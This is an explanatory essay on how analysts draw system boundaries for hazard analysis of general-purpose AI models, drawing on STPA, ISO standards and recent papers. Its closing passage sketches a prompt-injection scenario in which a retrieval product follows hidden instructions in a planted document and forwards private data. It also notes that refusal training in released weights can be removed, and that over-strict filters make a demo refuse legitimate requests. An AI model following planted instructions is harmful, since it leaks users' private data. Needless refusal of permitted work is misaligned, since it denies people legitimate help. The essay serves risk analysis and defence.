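# Drawing the system boundary for hazard analysis of general-purpose AI models

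## What a hazard analysis needs to know, and why a general-purpose model does not supply it

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a system could lead to harm. Engineers have done these studies since the 1940s, first for military equipment and later as a routine part of building nuclear plants and passenger aircraft. Every study starts from a description of what the system consists of, what it is for, who uses it, and where. If the description leaves out a part or a use, the analyst has no reason to ask how it might go wrong.

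General-purpose AI models make it hard to describe the system that a hazard analysis covers. These models can do a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different products; the best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots. The organisation that trains one knows a great deal about the model but rather little about where it will be used. Anyone analysing its hazards must first decide what to count as the system, without several of the usual facts.

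### Loss, hazard, risk and boundary

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) introduces the basic terms with the example of a construction company renovating the roof of a house. The loss the company wants to avoid is a worker's death. The hazard is that the roof has steep, bare edges from which a worker could fall. The system boundary runs around that one roof, because the company can put up fences there but not on the neighbour's roof.

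A loss is an outcome that the people affected want to avoid, such as death, injury, or the violation of a right. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. An unfenced edge, for example, can lead to an injury when someone stands close to it in rain or a gust of wind. The system boundary separates what the analysis examines from what it treats as surroundings. Rismani and colleagues draw that boundary around whatever someone can control, following a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

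In product safety, risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a harmful event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. On the roof, these would be the hours a crew spends near the edge, how often someone slips, and whether a harness stops the fall.

Moving the system boundary changes which hazards analysts find. Suppose a loose slate slides off a roof and hits someone on the pavement. If the boundary includes only the roof and the crew, the pedestrian is outside it, and the roofing company may never record that hazard, even though it could easily have hung a net below the gutter.

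### What the analyst normally starts with

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014) sets out the usual order of work. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, wrote it for committees that draft safety standards. The analyst first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else the product affects. The second step is to identify the intended use and assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. The analyst looks for hazards only in the third step, which covers installation, operation, maintenance, repair and disposal. The analyst then estimates each risk and reduces it until it is tolerable, repeating the cycle as needed.

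ISO/IEC define intended use as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, where there is none, "generally understood patterns of usage". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children and elderly people. Both definitions rely on accumulated experience. People know what a ladder is for, and manufacturers know how people misuse ladders. The place of use also matters, because an employer can train staff and insist on protective equipment, which nobody can do in a private home.

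A draft of the machinery safety standard ISO 12100 puts the "limits of machinery" before hazard identification and divides them into use, space, time and other limits. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, one of the oldest methods, analysts break a system into elements and ask how each could fail, so they need a list of parts before they start. In Hazard and Operability Studies, they use guidewords such as "more", "less" and "no" to look for deviations from the design intent, which first requires a statement of what the design is meant to do.

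ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, is a broader standard that covers every kind of risk in any organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. An ISO committee is reviewing a draft of its replacement. Under the standard, an organisation setting the scope should consider which decisions the work will inform, what time and location it covers, what it includes and excludes, who is responsible, and how it relates to other projects. The organisation should also study its context, including its contracts and networks of dependencies, and set criteria for how much risk it may take. It should then identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control". A boundary based on control can accommodate this last step by treating outside sources as conditions, as the roofer's analysis does with wind.

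ISO 31000 and Guide 51 can lead a company to different answers. An injury to a stranger counts in itself under Guide 51, whereas under ISO 31000 it enters the analysis through its effect on the organisation's objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the stages of its review from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, because Guide 51 is about harm to people. That seems the right priority for a hazard analysis, which has little use for a definition of risk that also covers missed sales targets.

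### The model, the product and the organisations around them

People often use a chatbot's name for both a model and a product. The model is the trained component that turns input into output. The product is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example of a product, which combines a model (at first GPT-3.5, later GPT-4) with a separate content filter.

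European law also distinguishes models from systems and attaches separate duties to each. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes one only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. "AI system" is thus the legal term for a product. The term usually covers AI agents, a loose name for products in which a model takes actions as well as answering, because, as the European Commission notes, an agent will usually have some form of interface.

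Three kinds of organisation are involved. The developer trains the model. A product builder makes a product using a model, often one from another company. A deployer uses the product in its own work. Under the AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the developer is the provider of the model and the product builder is a downstream provider. One company can hold more than one of these roles, and Article 3 expressly counts a company that builds on its own model as a downstream provider. A law firm that uses a drafting assistant is only a deployer, but if its technical staff retrain the underlying model on the firm's old contracts, they are also doing part of the developer's work.

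### Why nobody can list the uses

A narrow AI system, by contrast, is designed for a specific use. One of the cases that Rismani and colleagues analysed was a linear regression algorithm, under design in the Netherlands, that estimates the likelihood of late-onset sepsis in pre-term infants. It alerts clinicians to begin diagnostic tests, and a clinician makes the final decision. The patients, the users and the decision are all part of the design. The developer of a narrow system already specifies its use when choosing the training data. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the developer collecting accurate historical pairs of observation and outcome, then training a model to predict one from the other.

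The developer of a general-purpose model trains it to predict the next fragment of text across a large corpus, mostly from the internet, but expects others to use it for tasks that have little to do with predicting text. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, then makes the model better at conversation or more reliable on facts. Neither step determines what the model will be used for. Article 3 of the EU AI Act likewise identifies a general-purpose model by what it can do, and it defines "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for AI systems. Under the Act, then, a model has no intended purpose of its own for an analyst to look up.

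A language model takes whatever someone types, whereas the sepsis algorithm takes a fixed set of measurements. Some product builders narrow the input by configuring the model for one task. Others leave the product general and let each user decide in conversation what it is for, so even the product has no short list of uses.

Tools further widen the range of what a model can do. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish capabilities inherent in a model from those it acquires through external tools such as plugins. A product builder can also run a model in a loop with its environment, so that it acts, observes the result and acts again. A model that only drafts emails in one product can send them in another, and a developer that tested only the drafting has learned little about what happens when a wrong message is sent.

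After a model's release, others may change it or fine-tune it "into new models" (Recital 97). The developer's analysis describes the version the developer tested, but a product builder may be running a different one.

Finally, the developer knows only some of the buyers, or none of them. A model can reach the market through a software library, an online programming interface, a download or a physical copy. With an online interface, the developer may see the requests, but not the office or clinic where someone acts on the answers. With a download, the developer may not see even the requests.

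A steel mill does not know every building its beams will hold up, but it can publish a load rating that stays true in any of them. A general-purpose model has no comparable figure because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the capabilities of the most advanced models depend on context, prompting, the tools that others connect, and interactions with downstream systems. Developers can foresee some uses, and some publish model cards and system cards that describe intended uses and limitations. Ziosi and colleagues find that adoption of these documents is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Developers cannot compile a complete list of uses, but the standard procedure calls for the uses before it turns to the hazards.

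Rismani and colleagues' work on a generative model shows why the missing list matters. For the sepsis algorithm, a preliminary meeting with the people building it and one published paper gave them most of what they needed. For text-to-image models, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen participants, and the case still concentrated on a single creative use, making storyboards for video. They fitted their methods to the time and access available, so the difference in effort proves little by itself. But they had to choose a use before they could start the analysis, because the technology had no predefined use.

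### Four choices, and four widths for the first

An analyst who lacks a ready-made description has to make one, and that takes four choices.

1. **Which parts** of the technology and its surroundings fall inside the line.
2. **Which uses** count. The narrowest answer is the intended purpose alone. Adding reasonably foreseeable misuse widens it, and the AI Act's version of that term is broader than Guide 51's, since it also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.
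3. **Which harms** count. Guide 51 confines harm to people's health, property and the environment. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of the Union's fundamental-rights law and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A recruitment tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity may injure nobody, and an analyst working strictly from Guide 51 could pass over it.
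4. **Which stages** of the model's life the analysis covers: training, testing, release, later modification, withdrawal. Guide 51 takes in the complete life cycle. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, by contrast, leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The choices are separate, so two careful analysts can agree on three of them and still produce different lists of hazards. An organisation that reports "we assessed the model" has specified only the first, and perhaps not even that, since people also use "model" to mean a product.

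The first choice has four common settings, from narrow to wide.

| Width | Inside the line | Left as surroundings | Who is best placed to see inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The trained model and its behaviour in tests | Filters, tools, interface, users | The developer |
| The product | The model with its instructions, tools, filters and interface | The people who use it and their work | The product builder |
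| The deployment | The product with its users and workplace | Other organisations that use the same model | The deployer |
| All deployments together | Every product and workplace that relies on the model | The rest of society and the economy | No single organisation |

For an assistant that helps small firms pay their invoices, an analyst who draws the boundary around the model alone can ask how often it misreads an amount. Widening the boundary to include the product lets the analyst ask whether it can send a payment without a check. Including the people who use it adds the risk that a hurried clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, and including all the firms that use it adds the risk that thousands of them make the same mistake in the same week. Each wider boundary brings in more hazards, but it also takes the analyst further from the organisation that can inspect the model's internals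 and test it.

### Where the parts join

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and recorded the problems that remain open for the most advanced general-purpose systems. They report little guidance on drawing boundaries for systems that are modular or that combine parts from several vendors. ISO 42001, the AI management standard, suggests that an organisation work out its role as a producer, provider or customer of AI. That helps less when companies such as Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and when customers fine-tune what they buy. Some authors have proposed an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components. There is still no standard way to list what a product depends on, or to record which organisation is responsible for each connection between parts.

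According to them, this creates blind spots at integration points and weakens accountability downstream. For example, a developer might test its model with a filter in place and assume that product builders will keep one. A product builder might then read the good test results, assume they describe the model alone, and remove the filter because it slows the product down. Neither has analyzed the model without the filter. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a similar real failure, the 2010 Flash Crash. The stock market briefly collapsed, partly because of interactions between trading algorithms that were each working as intended, so studying any one of them alone would not have revealed a fault.

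Timing makes the joins harder to examine. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many of the harms emerge only after others have built it into applications that people use at scale. They also find that many developers' safety frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and cover the setting in which people use it less systematically.

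These findings come from a review of documents, so they show that guidance is thin but not how many accidents this has caused. Ziosi and colleagues treat the neglect of unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as a shortcoming of implementation, meaning that organisations broadly know what to do but do not do it. However, they class drawing consistent boundaries around modular systems as a challenge to traditional risk management itself, and they assign it to regulators, standards bodies, supply-chain experts, and developers at both ends of the chain.

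## Choosing the parts: draw the line around what someone can control

The roof example followed STPA's rule for choosing which parts to put inside the line. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts of a system that its designers have some control over. The handbook is the standard guide to STPA, which is based on a theory of accidents that Leveson put forward in the early 2000s. Her theory treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one broken part causes the next to break.

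Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", so nobody can discover the right boundary by inspecting the machine. They place it at the limit of control because safety engineers cannot remove hazards, or soften their effects, where they have no power. At a nuclear power plant, for example, the number of deaths after a release of radioactive material depends on the release, the distance to the nearest city and the wind. Engineers cannot steer the wind and probably cannot move the city, but they can keep the material inside the plant. The release is therefore the hazard. Deaths in the city still count as a loss, because the boundary limits only where analysts look for hazards.

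Indirect influence is enough to count as "some control." Aircraft designers cannot dictate what pilots do, but pilots belong in the analysis because designers shape what pilots see and how they train. Similarly, an AI developer that can only set contract terms for product builders has some control over them. The rule is also written as if the designers were one group, but with a general-purpose model they work at several companies, so a boundary that suits the product builder may be wrong for the developer.

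### What the boundary decides at each step

STPA has four steps, and the boundary affects all of them. In the first, the analyst lists losses, draws the boundary and names the hazards inside it. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. A failed brake is only one possible cause of that state, and analysts who name causes this early tend to miss others. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent. Being in flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could have an accident, because aircraft are meant to fly. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards, then turning each into a constraint, such as requiring the aircraft to keep a minimum distance from others.

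The analyst next draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Anything left outside the boundary gets no box of its own, so nobody asks who commands it or what feedback it gives. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that gives commands without the information needed to give them safely.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command on the diagram could be unsafe. It might be missing or given when it should not be. It might also come too early, too late or out of order, or stop too soon or go on too long. For example, an automatic brake command that is right on landing is dangerous during take-off. Analysts list an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists to catch it, because the safeguard may fail. The analysis misses any commands from a party that has no box on the diagram.

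The last step is to work out why an unsafe command would be given, or why a safe one would not be carried out correctly. STPA calls these explanations loss scenarios. In one from the handbook, an aircraft lands and its brake controller does not brake, even though no component has failed. The wheel-speed reading dropped briefly to zero while the anti-skid function was working, so the controller registered the aircraft as stationary. The analysis returns to the surroundings at this step, because a wet runway or a crosswind can also produce a misleading signal. The analyst treats them as conditions the design has to withstand.

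In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) object that fixing boundaries in advance narrows the risks and remedies that analysts consider. They tried a looser version of STPA on a GPT-based assistant that recommends hiking trails, and allowed hazards from outside the usual boundary. Using suggestions from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The search for hazards took minutes and cost under two dollars. They then explored controls for three of the 50.

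Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have anticipated that the assistant might send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions. They found this hazard by listing more of the people affected, but the control rule would not have excluded it, because the people who build the app can do something about it. Other items among the 50, such as the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, are missing safeguards more than hazards in the handbook's sense. The position paper has a single example, and it makes a better case for listing losses broadly than for giving up the boundary.

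### Nine boundaries for three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tested how well the rule works for AI. They applied STPA to three systems: the sepsis warning, the text-to-image models, and an algorithm under development in Canada that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The algorithm works through an artificial pancreas, without a person approving each dose, and uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The lead author learned about it by meeting regularly over some months with two researchers in that field, one of whom had built such algorithms. The team used what they learned from the three systems to write a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

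They drew three boundaries for each system and one control diagram for each boundary, making nine diagrams in all. But they advise drawing as many boundaries as needed to cover the places where someone has control over the losses in question.

| System | Boundary in development | Boundary in the middle | Boundary in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Collecting and processing data | Developing and evaluating the model | Clinical use by physicians |
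| Insulin dosing | Designing the algorithm | Running it in an artificial pancreas | Prescribing and monitoring in patient care |
| Text-to-image | Processing the training data | Combining several models in a public demo | Making a video for a client |

Each of these boundaries encloses an activity, usually with people in it, and a hazard in one activity can lead to a loss in another. A dataset that leaves out some patients is a hazard in the data boundary, but the loss may occur months later on a hospital ward. If a warning contributes to a wrong diagnosis, an analyst can use the diagrams to trace whether the fault began with missing data, a badly trained model, a physician who misread the warning, or two of these together.

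In PHASE, control is one of three grounds for choosing a boundary. The others are how much the analyst knows about each part and what regulation or policy requires the analysis to achieve. Choosing a boundary based on what the analyst knows is realistic but risky. Rismani and colleagues chose their text-to-image boundaries partly because those activities had the most public information. A product builder that followed the same reasoning could leave a supplier's model out of the analysis because the supplier discloses little about it, even though that lack of disclosure is a reason to be more suspicious of the model.

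### From "use of the demo" to one video

The text-to-image case is the closest to the problem of general-purpose models. The demo is a public tool where anyone can type a description and receive a picture, and people can use the pictures for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague, because they could not tell whether a given hazard was controllable inside it. If a false picture spreads as news, for example, who could have stopped it depends on who typed the description, for what purpose, and where the picture went next. A boundary around "use of the demo" doesn't specify any of these.

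They therefore narrowed the boundary to producing and publishing one specific output. A filmmaker uses the demo to make a storyboard, a series of sketches that show a client how a video will look. The diagram now has a client who sets requirements, a filmmaker who writes prompts and a viewer who watches the result. The three hazards are that the filmmaker cannot make the video, that the video does not meet the client's requirements, and that the video spreads false and harmful information.

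People could not act on that last hazard when the boundary was "use of the demo", but they can within the narrower boundary, through the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. The analysis identified nine unsafe control actions. In one, the client gives only vague goals and the filmmaker produces something misleading. Rismani and colleagues also describe artists from marginalised backgrounds getting worse pictures because of bias in the model.

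The product team assembles the demo, including its filters, and this work has its own boundary. The analysis assumed two filters around the image model, one screening prompts for adult content and one checking the finished picture. The product team sets the threshold for each. A threshold that is too strict makes the demo refuse legitimate requests, and one that is too lax lets harmful pictures out. In one loss scenario, the team launches with old thresholds that suited a different use, because the colleagues responsible for safety requirements had no time to update them. In another, the team gets no reports from the picture filter and so can't tell that its threshold is wrong. Testing the image model alone would reveal neither problem. The analysis found 16 unsafe control actions for this boundary and 22 for the one around training data, many of which involved safety requirements that arrived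 late or never.

Narrowing the boundary limits which uses the analysis covers. An analysis of a client's video is of little help in understanding a user who makes fake identity photographs with the same demo. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on STPA for each text-to-image boundary. At that rate, analyzing a hundred different uses would take 1,000 to 1,200 hours, plus time for the interviews.

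### Why the model got no boundary of its own

Rismani and colleagues did not centre any boundary on the trained model, because the people they consulted reported limited insight into what a model has learned and limited control over it. Developers choose the data, architecture, tests and filters, but they don't directly choose what the model learns in training. A boundary drawn tightly around the trained model would therefore enclose the part that people control least. For the text-to-image systems, the useful boundaries were upstream, around development, and downstream, around decisions about what to do with an image.

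In the insulin system, by contrast, the running algorithm decides how much insulin to give and when, and the patient has no direct way to correct it. An analyst can ask what happens to that decision if the glucose monitor misreads. With this boundary, the analysis identified 17 unsafe control actions, nearly all of them variations on too much or too little insulin.

The finding is about where analysts can best spend their time, and the model is still part of the system. Models appear in the diagrams, mostly as things that people control. Developers who cannot read what a model has learned can still retrain it, restrict it or decline to release it, which counts as some control by the handbook's low bar.

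A component can also change roles. If physicians are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, the physician sits at the top of the diagram and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the same software constrains the physician and becomes a controller. In the handbook's milder example, an aircraft's automation takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the brakes, but that arrangement is part of the aircraft's design. The alarm's role depends on a hospital policy that the software's developer may never see.

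Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistaking a command for feedback rarely changes the results, because the fourth step also examines faulty feedback. But the distinction does change who has to fix the problem. If the alarm is optional, the remedy may be better training for physicians, whereas if it is compulsory, the managers who wrote the policy are also responsible.

Boundaries also go out of date. The consultant Avi Harel (2026) criticises STPA for assuming that analysts can find most hazardous scenarios during design. Rismani and colleagues met the same difficulty and added a class of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. Their remedy is to repeat the analysis when the control structure changes, which a product builder can do only if it learns that the model has changed.

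The study shows that the method can be used on AI systems but leaves open how well it works. One author led all three analyses. Co-authors reviewed them, and the lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts, but no second team repeated the work. Different analysts might well have drawn different boundaries, and Rismani and colleagues warn that results can vary drastically with the scope chosen. They did not run another method alongside STPA on the three cases, but they mention an earlier comparison on text-to-image models, in which STPA gave a more structured search than Failure Mode and Effects Analysis and found more of the hazards that come from context. Neither medical system was guiding treatment at the time, and none of the three systems was an AI agent.

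### Is safety a property of the model?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the case against a model-only boundary further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe before specifying a context. McDermid, Jia and Habli point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that safety engineers have traditionally worked this way, assessing a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

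Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder with a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never receives. A model could refuse all such emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses can stop the attack because they operate where the harmful part is visible.

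Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about biological weapons. Most questions that an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. They criticize an OpenAI study that compared language models with the internet as a source of information but left out whether a model helps someone obtain a laboratory, reagents and equipment. This is a fair criticism of the study's boundary, although the answer would have to be worked out again for models much stronger than those of 2024.

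The argument is narrower than its title. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They accept that studying the model makes sense for flawed legal or medical advice, since a high error rate is a property of the model. They also allow exceptions within misuse. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. They first listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented.

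The handbook's test for a hazard helps to sort these cases. Writing a persuasive email could lead to harm, but it is part of a language model's purpose, as flying is part of an aircraft's, so the hazard has to lie in some wider system. Producing abuse material is a hazard of the model itself, because a developer can simply set out to prevent it. Much of biology is harder to classify, because an answer that helps a vaccine researcher may also help an attacker. People who accept the general argument can still disagree about how much a model should refuse in that area.

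### When the weights leave the product

O'Keefe (2024) replied directly two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is hard to fault as a general position, but there is a more specific reason to keep the model inside the boundary, which is that the model can end up outside the product.

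A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Those files don't include the filters, the monitoring of requests or the power to close an account. When a developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the new holder gets the model's full capabilities without these safeguards. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so a copy keeps the refusals, but the new holder can usually remove them with further training. An analysis of the product with its filters switched on would miss the hazards of a model run without these protections.

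Releasing a model's weights disables some defences outside the model but not others. An email scanner runs on the recipient's side and works equally well whoever runs the model. Monitoring is done by the company that hosts the model, and ends when someone else hosts it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that release may make little difference to safety if defences have to sit outside the model anyway. But they also call monitoring a notable advantage of closed models, because an investigator can judge an account on hundreds of requests, while the model has to accept or refuse each one as it arrives. For some kinds of misuse, then, release removes the best available defence. Narayanan and Kapoor propose comparing the added risk case by case, and in 2024 they judged it low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Both judgements need revisiting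 as models improve.

Before release, the developer can test the model without its filters, guard the files, and decide whether to publish, but it cannot recall copies once they are in circulation. Under the "some control" criterion, the bare model and the release decision also belong inside the developer's boundary while that control lasts. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a version of this approach, with tiered assessments before release and stricter conditions for more capable models. A product builder that rents access to the same model has no control over the files and can reasonably treat their theft as part of the surroundings.

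Testing the model by itself also gives early warning of attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but use it to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it because a developer has a reason not to look hard. It may find a danger it cannot remove, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

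### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed evaluating both the model and its context, using three layers of safety tests. Capability tests cover the technical parts, including outputs and training data. Human interaction tests cover what happens when people use the system, and systemic impact tests cover effects on society, the economy and the environment.

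For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model makes false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who is reading and on whether the product labels its output, so finding out requires studying users. Whether public trust in the news declines depends on things like fact-checkers and the habits of the press, and a decline may become visible only when millions of people use the model. Weidinger and colleagues call capability testing "critical, but insufficient". Different teams can work on the layers at the same time.

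The layers do not exactly match the boundary widths. Weidinger and colleagues use "AI system" for a model that may already have filters around it, so a capability test as they define it can measure either the bare model or part of a product. Someone who stole the model would get it without the filters, so a low rate of harmful answers with the filters on is little help in judging what the thief could do with it. A developer therefore has good reason to run the test with and without the filters and report both results.

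The layers also classify measurements but don't show who can act on them. If users trust false answers too readily, for example, the remedy might be to change the interface, staff training or the model. STPA's control diagrams help here because they show who controls what and who gets feedback on the result.

In practice, most evaluations tested the model itself. Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023, and found few that covered human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters of all the evaluations covered text output. The collection is three years old, and they do not claim it was complete. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label training data, still sets out the same three-layer framework. For effects on society that appear only after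 deployment, Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and experience with comparable technologies in advance.

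## Describing uses that cannot be listed

After analysts decide which parts belong inside the boundary, they have to decide which uses to examine. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, but analysts can state the conditions in which a product should work, sort uses into classes, work out scenarios that end in harm, or study what people already ask such models to do.

A pharmacy chain might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours, stock and repeat prescriptions. Customers could also ask it how much paracetamol to give a toddler, or get it to write a school essay. Each of the four substitutes would cover some of these uses and miss others.

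### An operating envelope

Engineers who build automated cars specify the conditions the car can handle, such as types of road and weather, in an operational design domain, also known as an operating envelope. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending this idea to AI in general. Any claim that a product is safe then holds only inside its envelope.

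Khlaaf argues that evaluating the safety of a general-purpose model without an envelope is "intractable" because the model has too many applications and therefore too many risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, but nobody has a standard way to approve a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

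The analyst describes each hazard under five categories:

- the application domain, such as health or law
- the people involved, from end users to those who label the training data
- the "vector", or the part of the system through which the hazard arises or spreads
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
- assets, such as data and money

One completed row concerns a skin cancer classifier. The hazard is that the training data under-represents some groups, so the classifier may miss a cancer when someone uses it on non-white skin. The row lists the domain as human health, the vector as training data and the protected characteristic as race. The method's main strength is that analysts have to consider every category, even if they see no risk there, including categories that a free discussion might skip.

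Khlaaf's template rates this hazard as critical and probable, but her paper leaves how to estimate likelihood to other work, since engineers cannot derive a failure rate from a model's design.

The categories work better as a checklist than as a description of limits. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 domains, including law, defence and the arts, and 19 protected characteristics. That makes 323 pairs before the analyst considers users or vectors. An envelope that admits all 17 domains rules out very little. Assessing each use separately could also take a very long time. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks in traffic to its chatbot, Claude. Assessing them all at the pace of Rismani and colleagues' text-to-image work would take at least 30,000 hours.

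The pharmacy can state a useful envelope because its chatbot has a narrow purpose. The chatbot serves adult customers, answers questions about the shops and their products, and leaves questions about doses to a pharmacist. The developer of the underlying model faces a harder choice because any envelope narrow enough to make assessment easy would exclude many of the customers it hopes to attract.

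Enforcing the envelope is harder than stating it. A car can check much of its envelope with sensors and a map, and can slow down or stop when heavy rain begins. A chatbot receives only text, which may not show the conditions that matter most, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer. A parent can phrase a question about a dose as a maths problem, so a filter for medical topics will catch only some of these requests.

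The pharmacy has firmer control over what the chatbot can access. If the chatbot has no access to prescription records, nobody can use it to change a prescription, whatever they type. An envelope for a text-based product is therefore more dependable when it limits tools, data and accounts than when it limits the user's purpose.

An envelope that is too narrow can also make a product look safer than it is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn of this in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular context. Assessors who need a manageable argument may choose a context narrower than the real one, and so leave out some of the risks. The pharmacy would make this mistake if it wrote "no dosing advice" in its envelope and then never tested what happens when a worried parent asks for some.

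### Classes of use and misuse

Analysts can also group uses into classes and examine each class once, writing down who is using the product, for what, and what depends on the answer. At the pharmacy, one class might be customers checking whether a shop has a product in stock, where a wrong answer could mean a wasted trip. The misuse classes might include parents relying on the chatbot for a dose, children using it alone, and strangers trying to access someone else's records. These classes follow Guide 51's headings of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which have their own legal meanings for product builders.

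Classes take little effort to write, and organisations can share them. Ziosi and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, provides for "use-case profiles" that adapt its guidance to sectors such as finance and healthcare. A second pharmacy chain could start from the first one's classes and spend its time on the differences.

It is hard to decide how broad each class should be. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT conversations into 24 topics and combines these into broader groups, such as "Practical Guidance". As Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT*, this group does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. Such groups may be adequate for measuring demand, but a hazard analyst needs to separate these two questions. A sensible rule is to split a class whenever two uses in it involve different hazards or need different safeguards.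 Under that rule, "product questions" is too broad for the pharmacy, because a mistake about sunscreen matters much less than a mistake about blood thinners.

Misuse is harder to classify than intended use, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating it as immature. Analysts can borrow from published lists of AI risks, but a long list can look complete when it isn't. They can also consult databases of past incidents, but many of these depend on voluntary reports, which may overrepresent events that attracted publicity compared with the most likely or most severe ones.

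Companies may also have an interest in how they draw the classes, because a company can save money by describing its product so that it falls into a lightly regulated class. Someone who does not benefit from the classification should therefore review the classes.

### Scenarios that start from what could go wrong

A risk scenario describes a path from a model's behaviour or use to a loss. Analysts who write scenarios can identify uses that nobody has tried yet, which they are unlikely to find by grouping familiar uses.

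The approach adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how well this method transfers to AI. The classical method assumes that engineers can identify most failure modes in advance, which they cannot do for a system with open-ended abilities. In one recent alternative, analysts choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and method of attack, then estimate how often attempts begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm would follow.

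Wisakanto and colleagues aim for breadth because they think a rough answer to an important question is often worth more than a precise answer to a minor one. An analyst using their method works through a taxonomy with four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the inputs, settings and connections that let it act. Impact domains are where the harm falls, whether on individuals, society or the natural world.

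The analyst imagines each item in the taxonomy at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. The analyst considers harm from incompetence, as when the pharmacy's chatbot gives an adult dose for a toddler, and harm from competence, as when a system helps someone write a convincing forged prescription. Ordinary accuracy tests are better at finding the first problem than the second.

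The analyst then traces a path from the system to the harm. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI product can add outside documents to the store of information it consults. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the product adds it to the store. Later, while answering a user's question, the product retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards private data to an outsider. A list of user requests would not have revealed the problem, because the question was ordinary.

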